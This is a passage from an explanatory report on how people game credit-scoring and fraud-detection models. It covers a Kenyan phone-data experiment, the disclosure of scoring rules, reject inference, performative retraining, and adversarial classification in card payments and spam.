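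People also differed in how easily they could fake behaviour, which causes trouble for a score. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only about 9% easier than the others, so asking about skills would explain only a little of the variation. The differences between people were largest for the behaviours that were easiest to fake on average, and grew almost in proportion to that ease. This is a good reason for a cautious scoring rule to put less weight on those behaviours.

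### The price of disclosure

The final stage ran from November 2019 to January 2020 and resembled a real scoring system more closely. A participant might read that the app would pay her up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that she was a high earner. Other versions paid people for resembling someone intelligent, married or good with technology. One of two rules, chosen at random, set the payment. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops the less useful features. The robust rule predicted the same characteristic but used the cost estimates to allow for faking. Both used at most three behaviours so that people could read them on a small screen.

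For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents. It dropped the payment for texts received and instead deducted 0.121 cents each for evening texts, which are harder to fake.

The experiment also randomly varied how much participants knew. Some learned only the characteristic and the maximum reward. Others saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that calculated the payment for any mix of calls and texts. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39% when they had to guess. Many of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

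The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what a participant received and what they would have received if the app had used the characteristic's true value. The largest possible payment was about $10.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from behaviour in control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

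The 2025 draft reports that disclosure reduced the standard rule's performance by 23%, while the loss was 9.3% with the robust rule. The same percentages follow from the errors in the August 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, since $4.64 is 23% more than $3.78 and $4.13 is 9.3% more. The figures in an earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), were 23% and about 8%.

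Both percentages are measured against the hidden standard rule, so 9.3% is the loss to an institution that publishes its formula and switches to the robust rule at the same time. Publishing the robust rule raised its error by 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13, compared with keeping it hidden. The comparison with the hidden standard rule is more useful to a lender that keeps an ordinary score secret and is considering publication.

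When both formulas were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was $0.19 and could easily have arisen by chance, since the comparison used fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule.

Another check in the appendix weakens the 23% figure. Some participants had earlier earned money for the very behaviours in the rule that later scored them, which might have taught them to fake those behaviours. When these people are excluded, the disclosed robust rule still does better than the disclosed standard rule, with an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68. But the standard rule's error was higher when the formula was hidden, at $5.12. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45, so it does not show that disclosure helps, but this group provides no evidence that disclosure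 hurts the standard rule either. The robust rule's advantage is therefore better supported than the harm from disclosure.

### How far the result reaches

Nobody in the experiment received a loan, because financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending to their subjects. They instead paid people whose phone use resembled that of a certain type of person, so the score predicted a characteristic recorded beforehand rather than repayment. The study shows that people will change their phone use to suit a formula when a few dollars are at stake, and that a scoring rule can account for this, but not how much a lender would lose to gaming or save by preventing it.

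The disclosed condition may overstate ordinary gaming, because few lenders would give applicants the exact formula and a calculator, and the challenges openly invited people to earn money by changing their behaviour. It may also understate gaming, because participants had only one week to respond to each challenge. Loan applicants can experiment for months, share what they learn and pay others for help, and over time they may borrow much more than the few dollars at stake in the experiment.

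The scores also predicted poorly. Natural phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' income and about the same share of the variation in their intelligence, probably because the sample was small and fairly uniform and the researchers observed each person only briefly. A lender with a more accurate score would put larger weights on behaviour and so give people more reason to change it.

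Björkegren and colleagues preferred to test characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially. They acknowledge that this tends to favour cases sensitive to gaming, so the average benefit across all possible targets would probably be smaller. The trial also lost one week of data to a server failure, and the team computed most of the robust rules with a minor error in the distribution of gaming ability. They later calculated that the median rule in use still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected method.

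The behavioural model was better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. It forecast an error of about $7.80 for the disclosed standard rule, when the actual error was $4.64, but its forecast for the robust rule was within about ten cents. The researchers conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that encourage gaming, and that a firm may not need precise cost estimates. They asked 171 people, a few of them experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses still removed most of the extra error for income, but did not reduce it for intelligence.

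A simpler remedy did almost as well for predicting income. Restricting the standard method to the half of the behaviours that were hardest to fake reduced its predicted error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule. For intelligence, the same restriction discarded useful information and made the prediction slightly worse. These results also come from simulations using the same behavioural model, and a firm would still need some estimate of how hard each behaviour is to fake to decide which ones to exclude.

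### Secrecy as a defence

Secrecy worked well in the experiment. When the standard rule was hidden, its error was only about 3% higher than the control weeks had suggested. Participants who knew only the target often guessed wrongly what to do, and most of their estimated changes went in the unrewarded direction. But the design protected the secret with two restrictions that the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards did not face. Participants who had seen the formula for a characteristic never got a hidden version of the same challenge, and each challenge lasted only a week.

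Secrecy can also harm the institution that relies on it. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues study applicants who cannot see the rule and try to learn it. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra error an institution makes by hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming, and give a condition under which this price is positive, so publishing the rule is better. The school, for example, demands 150 books because it expects families with 51 to buy 99 more. If the number is secret, some of those families will buy too few, and the school will turn away children it meant to admit.

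The same mistake can occur under a published rule if people do not respond as the institution assumed. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this over-defence in *Beyond Rational Illusion*. Suppose a lender wants borrowers with a true score of at least 600 and expects applicants to add up to 20 points by gaming, so it sets the cutoff at 620. It then refuses an applicant with a true score of 610 who does not game. In the opposite case, under-defence, applicants game more than the lender expected. If they can add 40 points, someone with a true score of 585 can reach 625 and get the loan.

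Lv and colleagues trace both errors to three regularities from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. People give losses more weight than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and exaggerate small probabilities. An applicant far below the cutoff may give up even though the effort would be worthwhile, while another may do more than the cutoff requires for fear of rejection. In this account, aversion to losses can produce either response, so a lender could not tell from the theory alone whether to raise or lower its cutoff. Lv and colleagues prove their results mathematically. They rely on others' studies, including two from 2025 by Ebrahimi and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, for evidence that people depart from the rational model when they game a score.

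The Kenyan data provide a partial test of the rational model on people with money at stake. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as the model implies when costs are quadratic. Participants seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, whereas a simple reading of loss aversion would suggest the opposite. But few participants faced penalties, and a person who makes three calls a week cannot cut out more than three. The forecast of $7.80 was too high, which shows that the rational model can overstate gaming. A lender that made a similar error would over-defend against gaming.

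Disclosing a scoring rule has benefits that prediction error doesn't measure. Applicants can challenge a wrong decision only if they know how the lender reached it. The European Union's data protection law requires firms to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. A lender could discourage gaming by keeping its rule vague, since people who dislike risk will do less to earn an uncertain reward. Björkegren and colleagues point out that this would defeat a main purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how a system evaluates them.

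### Faking a feature and improving the outcome

People cannot become better borrowers in the original game, which fixes the true labels in advance, or in the experiment. In Nairobi, sending fewer texts for a week could not make anyone richer or more intelligent, so any change people made in response to the formula was gaming. Loan repayment is different, because some of the things people do to raise a score also make them more likely to repay.

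The one-behaviour model can be extended to show why this matters. Suppose that one more unit of x raises true quality by m. A person who responds to the rule by moving β/c units gains β²/c in score and mβ/c in quality. The score then overstates the person's improvement by

(β − m) × β/c

With pure faking, m is zero and the whole gain in score is error. If m equals β, the behaviour causes the outcome as strongly as the rule assumes, and the score remains accurate no matter how much people differ in their ability to change. A lender would then benefit from publishing the rule, because borrowers who responded to it would become safer.

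A lender cannot learn m from old records, because a behaviour can predict repayment equally well whether it causes repayment or merely accompanies it. Among the mobile-money savers in Kenya and Tanzania, for example, a borrower who builds up a balance to qualify for a larger loan has a reserve to draw on in a bad month. Another who borrows the same sum from a cousin, and returns it once the lender has checked the account, has the same recorded balance but keeps no reserve.

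A common precaution is to restrict a model to features with a plausible causal link to the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues noted in 2020 that this can make people's response to the model desirable. But the lender has to know which links are causal, and may lose useful information by leaving out other features. To estimate m directly, a lender could reward a random group of customers for saving, then track whether their balances last and whether they repay their loans. The Kenyan experiment randomised rewards in this way but measured only how easily behaviour changed. A lender that copied it without tracking repayment might give savings less weight because balances are easy to change, which would weaken a good reason to save.

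## A lender that retrains on its own decisions

A lender usually fits its model more than once. It approves some applicants, sets their interest rates, waits to see who repays, and refits the model to the results. Those results depend on the old model. The lender has no repayment data on applicants it refused, some borrowers may have defaulted because their rate was high, and applicants have had time to adapt to the score.

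An invented lender shows these loops over several rounds. It makes one-year loans of $1,000, approves any group whose estimated default rate is below 20%, and has so far charged everyone 20% interest. It pays 5% for its own funds and recovers nothing when a borrower defaults, so on a group with default rate p it breaks even at the interest rate r that satisfies

(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05

The lender now charges each group its break-even rate and refits its estimates every year. To keep the feedback loops separate, suppose that each of three groups is subject to only one loop.

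- Newcomers to the country have a true default rate of 12%. The lender has lent to only 20 of them, and by bad luck 5 defaulted, so it estimates 25% and refuses them all.
- Market traders default at a rate of 15% when they pay 20% interest. Each extra point of interest adds a twelfth of a point to their default rate.
- 1,000 applicants have low card balances, and 8% of them default. When a low balance earns a cheaper loan, riskier people pay down their cards for a week to look the same. These imitators default at a rate of 20%. There are 500 of them when the estimate for low balances is 8%, and their number falls steadily to zero as the estimate rises to 20%.

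| Estimated default rate | Newcomers | Market traders | Low card balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the old records | 25% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| After one retraining | 25% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
| After two | 25% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| After three | 25% | 15.3% | 11.3% |

The estimate for low balances overshoots and then settles near 11.2%, and the estimate for traders settles almost at once. The estimate for newcomers never changes, because the lender collects no data that could correct it. If chance had instead produced an estimate of 5%, the lender would have approved the newcomers, seen 12% of them default, and corrected the estimate within a year. Retraining therefore corrects estimates that are too favourable but can preserve those that are too harsh.

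### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Researchers call outcomes selective labels when a decision-maker sees them only for the cases it let through. The harm they do depends on how the lender chose. If it used only the information on file, applicants with identical files had the same chance of approval, and statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random". The accepted applicants are then a fair guide to refused applicants with similar files, although there may be few accepted applicants whose files are similar enough. If a loan officer overrules the score because of something that isn't on file, accepted and refused applicants with identical files can differ in risk. American mortgage lenders created such differences when they used soft information.

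Reject inference means guessing the outcomes of refused applicants and adding them to the training data. The crudest method treats every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another, called parcelling, sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assigns defaults in each band at a rate the analyst chooses, usually higher than among accepted applicants in the same band. A lender can instead leave the refused applicants out and give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them. The Heckman model, from 1979, estimates the approval decision and the loan outcome together to allow for unrecorded factors that affect both.

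These methods are hard to test because a lender does not normally know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had rare data from Monedo, a company that made small consumer loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applicants without scoring them. Monedo also had records of 39,579 applicants accepted by score and 18,047 refused, with 2,409 features for each, including bank transactions and clicks on the application form. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months. Of the loans Monedo had approved by score, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those approved without scoring.

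The researchers used the unscored loans to check how well a lender could judge a model from its accepted loans alone. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad borrower than to a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Estimates from accepted loans were typically off by 0.123, a large error for a model whose true AUC was about 0.80. Estimates of the share of bad loans among the applicants a model would approve were also off, by about 3.6 percentage points.

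Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which measure the size of an error but not its direction. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the estimates from accepted loans as too optimistic. In their simulation, the estimate based on accepted applicants was that 1.4% of approved loans would go bad, when the true figure was about 21%. The direction is less obvious for the AUC, because accepted applicants resemble one another and may be harder to rank.

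Their remedy for evaluation is to include refused applicants in the test sample and give each a probability of default, which can come from the score the lender used to refuse them. A computer uses these probabilities to draw a random good or bad outcome for each refused applicant, then calculates the accuracy measure on the whole sample. It repeats this many times and averages the results. This reduced the typical error in the AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and the error in the share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 points. The old scores are biased, but in simulations even badly distorted scores gave better estimates than leaving the refused applicants out.

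Reject inference improved the models much less. The table shows the AUC on the unscored loans and the share of bad loans if the lender approved the safest 20–40% of applicants, the range Monedo usually approves.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All treated as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman model (two-step version) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
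| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Similar accepted applicants given more weight | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Treating every refused applicant as bad was worse than ignoring them. If Monedo accepted 20–40% of applicants and the unscored loans are typical, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the people it refused would have repaid. The best method, which the researchers designed, labels refused applicants selectively. It drops those who differ most from accepted applicants, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the clearest cases among the rest, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the estimated accuracy stops improving. In the simulation, the best models used labels for only about 3–9% of refused applicants, and errors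 in the labels outweighed the benefit of adding more labels.

The simulation also covered 500 rounds in which a lender approved applicants and retrained its model. The model improved as data accumulated, but never performed as well as one trained on the outcomes of all applicants. On average, the share of approved loans that went bad was about 6 percentage points higher. Selective labelling closed about a quarter of that gap. The Heckman model did better only when staff overruled the score in more than about a fifth of cases, which would be unusual at an automated lender such as Monedo.

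Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that their training method would add $2.97 of profit per loan and that better evaluation would add $29.27, mainly by helping the lender choose how many applicants to accept. They assumed loans of $375 at 17.33% interest, based on American figures, and a loss of half the amount due on each bad loan. The $29.27 estimate is doubtful because they also put the gain at no more than 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan.

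### When the interest rate causes the default

Ordinary loan records exaggerate how much high interest rates increase defaults, because lenders charge higher rates to people they consider risky. Suppose that 25% of borrowers charged 50% interest default, compared with 10% of those charged 20%. The records don't show how much of the 15-point difference is due to the interest rate and how much to the borrowers. A lender can find out by varying rates at random.

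A large Mexican bank did this with a credit card that accounted for 15% of all first-time formal loans in the country. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018, last revised 2025) analyses the experiment. The sample was 144,000 clients new to banking, according to *Expanding Financial Access Via Credit Cards*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. Over 26 months, 19% of borrowers defaulted. Cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points reduced default by 2.5 percentage points.

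The invented market traders respond at this rate, so their default rate rises only from 15% to 15.3%. The effect may be even weaker for new borrowers. Castellanos and colleagues found that even large cuts in the interest rate did not change default among the newest borrowers. A lender that scores first-time applicants might therefore see little self-fulfilling default, at least on a card like this one. The effect could be different for a loan with fixed instalments, because a rise in the interest rate raises every payment.

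If the traders responded ten times as strongly, retraining would raise their estimated default rate to 17.9% and then to 21.6%. The lender would then refuse them all and stop collecting data on them. It would be right to stop lending, because no interest rate would let it break even with so strong a response. But its records would overstate how often traders default at the old interest rate of 20%, which could mislead another lender with cheaper funds.

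A high rate can also change who accepts the loan. Suppose that half the traders have a 10% chance of default and half a 20% chance, and the lender can't distinguish them. At 23.5% interest, half of the safer traders find a cheaper lender. The default rate among those who remain is 16.7%, although nobody has become more likely to default. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of people who know more than the lender to accept the offers that are too generous to them. The Mexican experiment could not measure this effect because it changed the rates of people who already held the card.

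### When repeated retraining settles down

The lender's estimates settled in two of the three groups because each adjustment led to a smaller one. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for estimates to settle in this way. It depends on three numbers. One measures how strongly the population responds to a change of model, and the other two describe the shape of the loss function.

The first number, ε, is the sensitivity of the distribution map. It limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

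W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side contains the distance between the settings of two models. On the left, W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the populations they produce. This is the smallest average distance that cases in one population would have to move to turn it into the other. Small changes to a model with low sensitivity have small effects on the people it scores.

Smoothness, β, limits any change in the slope of the loss function to β times the change in the settings or the case. Strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from their best value. A sharply curved loss function has a well-defined lowest point that shifts little when the data change.

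Write G(θ) for the model that retraining produces from the data collected under θ. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for any two models,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖

To see why, suppose the two models are a distance d apart. Their populations then differ by at most εd, so the slope of the expected loss at any candidate model differs by at most βεd between the two populations. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, that difference can move the loss's lowest point by at most βεd/γ.

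If εβ/γ is less than 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining then approaches a single stable point from any starting model. If the ratio is one half, for example, ten rounds reduce the remaining distance to less than a thousandth of the original. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a forecast θ between 0 and 1 of an outcome that is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is wrong every time, although a constant forecast of ½ would have a quarter of the squared error.

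For the market traders, the model is a single number, the estimated default rate. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. Near an estimate of 15%, one more point of estimated default raises the break-even interest rate by about 1.45 points, which raises actual default by a twelfth of that, or 0.12 points. So ε is about 0.12, and each round of retraining removes most of the remaining error. If default responded ten times as strongly to the interest rate, ε would be 1.2 and each round would move the estimate further from its stable value.

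The same assumptions limit the distance between a stable point and the performative optimum:

distance ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the traders L is 2, which gives a limit of about 24 percentage points, far too loose to be useful to a lender. The actual distance is about 5 points, because the stable estimate is 15.3% and the estimate with the lowest squared error is about 10.5%. With the lower estimate, 14.8% of traders would default. Understating the risk reduces the error because it makes the loans cheaper and default slightly rarer, and so easier to predict, as with the biased coin. But the lender would then charge 17.3% for loans that need 23.2% to break even, so the stable estimate is better for its profits.

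Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a public credit-scoring dataset, using a model that predicted default from features such as income and the number of open credit lines. Simulated applicants changed the features they could manipulate, and changed them more when the model gave them more weight, but their chance of default stayed the same. The researchers varied ε, which measures how strongly applicants respond to the model, from 0.01 to 1,000. Retraining settled within a few rounds when responses were weak, but successive models moved further apart when responses were very strong. The simulation can't show whether a real lender's retraining would settle, because it used a formula to generate the responses of real people and because ε depends on the units of the features.

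The theorem also assumes that the lender observes outcomes for everyone the model scores. The lender observes none for the newcomers, so its estimate for them stays at 25%. A lender that checked only whether its model had stopped changing would mistake this for success.

### Sampling errors that carry over

So far, each retraining has used data on the whole population. A real lender has a limited number of loans, so its estimates contain sampling error. Perdomo and colleagues can then guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable point, and only if ε is less than half the previous limit. The number of cases they require grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is of little use to a lender like Monedo, which has 2,409 features.

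Feedback also makes the error harder to measure. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, split the error in a newly trained model into two parts. The first comes from the latest sample. The second arises because the lender collected that sample under the previous model, which differed slightly from the one it would have used with perfect information. An ordinary confidence interval covers only the first part.

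A model with one setting shows how much this can matter. Suppose each sample adds a variance of s², and retraining multiplies any small error in the previous model by g. The variance of the total error then follows

V(next) = s² + g²V

and settles at s²/(1 − g²). In the example at the start of the report, where a lender retrained the slope of its scoring rule, g was about −0.3, so the true standard error is only 5% larger than the usual one. If g is 0.9, retraining still converges, but the true standard error is 2.3 times as large, and an interval that should contain the right value 95% of the time does so only about 61% of the time.

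Gao and colleagues derive corrected intervals for models with many settings. To use them, a lender must know how strongly the model affects its data, which it can estimate by deploying slightly altered versions of the model. Their experiments used artificial data, a partly simulated school programme and a routing task for language models, but no loan data. In these tests, conventional intervals often missed the stable point, and repeated retraining did not always fix this.

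### Several lenders learning at once

Lenders also watch one another, and applicants copy what worked for other people. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models a market in which both sides learn this way. Each lender sets a medium or a high threshold. Creditworthy applicants can apply as they are or pay 5 to raise their score further. Other applicants can fake a better score for 1 or truly improve for 5. A loan is worth 50 to the applicant. The lender gains 15 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. Faked scores pass the medium threshold but not the high one, which also excludes creditworthy applicants who haven't raised their score. From time to time, a lender or applicant compares its results with a randomly chosen peer's and tends to copy the peer if the peer did better.

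Suppose that lenders are strict, creditworthy applicants pay to raise their scores, and the rest fake improvement. No one gains by changing what they do. A creditworthy applicant who stopped paying to raise their score would save 5 but lose a loan worth 50. The others would be rejected even if they improved, so they fake because it costs less. A lender that lowered its threshold would approve the same good borrowers as before, plus everyone who faked.

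A lenient market can also last, with creditworthy applicants making no special effort and the others faking, but only if most applicants are creditworthy. If their share is q, a lender with a medium threshold earns 15q − 50(1 − q) per applicant. A strict lender would earn nothing, because nobody would meet its threshold. Leniency is therefore profitable only if q is more than 50/65, or about 77%. When half the applicants were creditworthy, the simulated market was strict almost all the time. The lenders made no errors, but every creditworthy applicant had to make an unnecessary effort.

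Having fewer lenders can make this worse. Couto and colleagues also tried a medium threshold that detects every fake, which normally led to the best outcome for everyone. The strict state almost never appeared with 100 lenders, but it appeared about 14% of the time with 10, because a chance move towards strictness can spread more easily through a small group. But when lenders could not detect fakes and 80% of applicants were creditworthy, the strict state was most common with about 30 lenders. In an earlier version of the model, in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), strict lenders could tell refused applicants how to qualify, and behaviour went round in cycles. These theoretical results use invented payoffs and show only that a market can get stuck or keep changing even if every participant copies what works.

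### What the remedies cost

Approving some applicants at random is the most direct remedy for selective labels. If a lender approves a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each one can represent 50 such applicants in the training data. The lender then observes outcomes that reject inference can only guess. With a sample the size of Monedo's (1,967 loans), it can estimate the overall default rate to within about 2 percentage points.

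Approving applicants at random costs the lender money because 66% of the loans go bad. Kozodoi and colleagues assumed that a good loan earns $65 and a bad one loses $155, so the average random approval loses about $80 and the whole sample loses about $158,000. A firm that makes 100,000 loans a year would recover this in a year if the information improved its profit by $1.58 per loan, but a small lender might never recover it. Random approval also harms some borrowers, who default on loans that the lender expected them to struggle with.

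A lender can limit these losses by making the random loans small. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a Nigerian digital lender that approved half of 46,937 trial participants regardless of credit score. It capped their first loans at random amounts between about $2.75 and $35.75, and offered larger loans to those who repaid on time. The average cap was about $17, so the lender risked at most about $400,000 on first loans to that half. The trial was meant to measure how credit affected well-being, but the same design would supply the outcomes a scoring model is missing. Small loans provide weaker evidence about large ones, because a borrower who repays $10 might not repay $500.

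Random approvals don't show how people respond to interest rates or to the score itself. The lender needs to set rates at random to measure their effect, which means charging some customers more or less than it thinks best. To anticipate gaming, it has to estimate how easily applicants can change each feature, as the researchers in Nairobi did by paying 1,557 people.

A wrong estimate can be worse than none. Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025), in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, show this with a linear score. In a version with one feature, let the score be bx, and suppose that applicants raise x by kb. The error, apart from unavoidable noise, is

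(1 − b)² + k²b⁴

A lender that believes k is 1 chooses b = 0.59. If k is actually 4, the error is 2.1, compared with 1 for a lender that ignores the feature and gives everyone the same score. Everyone in this example games by the same amount, so a lower intercept would again remove the damage. In practice, the danger comes from misjudging how much people differ. Bracale and colleagues propose estimating the cost of gaming by comparing applicants' features before and after they encounter a model, or under several models if the lender has no data from before the launch. The method has to restrict the possible cost functions, because a lender cannot learn from a few deployments how people would respond to every possible rule.

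Retraining less often is easier and gives loans more time to be repaid or default, but it only slows the feedback loops. The estimate for low card balances would still settle near 11.2%, and the newcomers would still get no loans. Errors from other causes would also build up between retrainings. If a recession raises the default rate by half a percentage point each quarter, a model retrained once a year falls up to 2 points behind, even before allowing for the time loans take to go bad.

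A lender can retrain in smaller steps, moving its model only part of the way towards the best fit each time. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, this also reached a stable point when borrowers' responses were weak, but it took more rounds and still failed when they were very strong. Pooling old and new data similarly reduces the influence of the latest batch. In one of the simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, pooling stopped a model from alternating between two bad versions. After a real change in the economy, however, the old records would slow the model's adjustment.

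## Card and payment fraud detection

A card issuer has a few milliseconds to accept or refuse an online payment, whereas a lender can take days over an application and then waits months to learn whether the borrower repays. Some of the payments come from criminals who want the issuer to make a mistake. As in lending, the issuer's decisions affect which outcomes it later learns about.

### How a payment gets its label

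Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on the one their industrial partner uses every day. It has five layers of control:

- The payment terminal checks such things as the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
- Blocking rules written by investigators refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent. They have to be fast and raise very few false alarms.
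- The issuer authorises the remaining payments and compares each one with the cardholder's earlier spending. Scoring rules, also written by investigators, give a high score to patterns they already recognise.
- A model fitted to labelled past payments estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent.
- Investigators examine the payments with the highest scores and phone the cardholders. If a payment was fraudulent, they block the card.

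In this design the model scores a payment after authorisation, so an alert mainly protects the card against further fraud. The phone call also labels the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and the issuer can use that label when it retrains the model that night. But investigators have time for only a few calls, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed they could check 100 cards a day.

Cardholders supply other labels by disputing payments they don't recognise. This can take weeks, because people check their statements at different times and disputes involve paperwork. If nobody complains within a set period, such as a month, the issuer counts the payment as genuine, so any fraud that went unnoticed enters the training data as a genuine payment. Payments that a blocking rule refuses don't enter the data.

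Suppose criminals find a kind of payment that the model rates as safe, and make 50 such payments a day. Investigators see none of them, so the recent labels contain no examples of the scheme. If complaints take 30 days to become labels, the criminals can make 1,500 payments before the first one affects the model.

### An opponent who wants the model to fail

A fraudster profits only from the issuer's mistakes and can keep trying, unlike a loan applicant who games a score. If a model stops 98% of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 87%. The detection rate on past attempts predicts future losses poorly, because the fraudster will repeat any attempt that worked.

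In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, eleven years before Hardt and colleagues published their game between Jury and Contestant. They pointed out that methods for drifting data don't solve the problem, because those methods don't account for data that changes in response to the classifier.

In their game, the adversary can alter malicious cases but not innocent ones, and each alteration has a cost. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of alterations that would get a case x accepted, and makes them if

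W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W(x, x′) is the cost of turning x into the disguised case x′, and ΔU is the gain from getting it past the classifier. The game isn't zero-sum. Money spent on a disguise doesn't go to the issuer, and blocking an innocent case hurts the issuer without helping the adversary.

The classifier can respond by predicting which cases the adversary would disguise and how they would then look. An invented example shows how this changes its decisions. A bank considers a missed fraud three times as bad as a blocked genuine payment, so it blocks any group of payments in which more than a quarter are fraudulent. On a typical day, 100 payments look suspicious, 80 of them fraudulent, and 220 look borderline, 20 of them fraudulent. The criminals behind the 80 suspicious frauds can easily make them look borderline, but the other criminals can't change how theirs look.

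| Situation | Fraud among suspicious payments | Fraud among borderline payments | Frauds missed | Genuine payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise, bank blocks suspicious payments | 80% | 9% | 20 | 20 |
| Criminals disguise their payments | 0% | 33% | 100 | 20 |
| Bank blocks borderline payments instead | 0% | 33% | 0 | 200 |
| Criminals drop the disguise | 80% | 9% | 80 | 200 |

The bank then goes back to its original rule and the cycle starts again. If a missed fraud counts as three blocked payments, the average harm across the four situations is equivalent to 260 blocked payments. Blocking both groups permanently would reduce this to 220, provided that the criminals could not afford a better disguise. As with the lender's scoring rule, fitting each new model to the latest data is worse here than choosing one that allows for how the criminals will respond.

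Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on email spam, for which data were easy to obtain. In one collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter that anticipated the changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two. The spammer's changes made legitimate messages easier to recognise, just as the suspicious group in the table contains only genuine payments once the criminals have left it. In another test, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages, and the filter that anticipated the changes missed 164.

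When the two sides kept responding to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. The experiment assumed that each side fully knew the other's costs and that the spammer fully knew the ordinary filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic and studied an adversary who has to learn about the classifier first. They found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, so secrecy may give such models only limited protection.

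### Learning from alerts and late complaints

An issuer can retrain its model on two kinds of label. Investigators' labels are recent but cover only cards that the model flagged, while delayed labels cover almost every authorised payment but may be out of date. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared ways of using them on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that delayed labels arrived after a week, and counted how many of the 100 cards checked each day had been used fraudulently. The table gives average results for the 2014–2015 data. The AUC, used earlier for credit scores, measures how well a model ranks all payments by risk.

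| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both kinds in one model | 25 | 0.91 |
| Correct labels for all recent payments (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| A separate model for each kind, with the two scores averaged | 37 | 0.94 |

The model trained only on investigators' labels was the worst at ranking payments overall because it had few examples of ordinary ones. But it was good at ranking the riskiest payments, the only ones investigators have time to check. A single model trained on both kinds of label lost this advantage because the delayed labels far outnumbered the investigators' labels. The combined method even found more fraudulent cards than the model with correct labels for all recent payments, but the comparison is uneven because the combined method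 drew on 15 days of payments and the other model used only 7.

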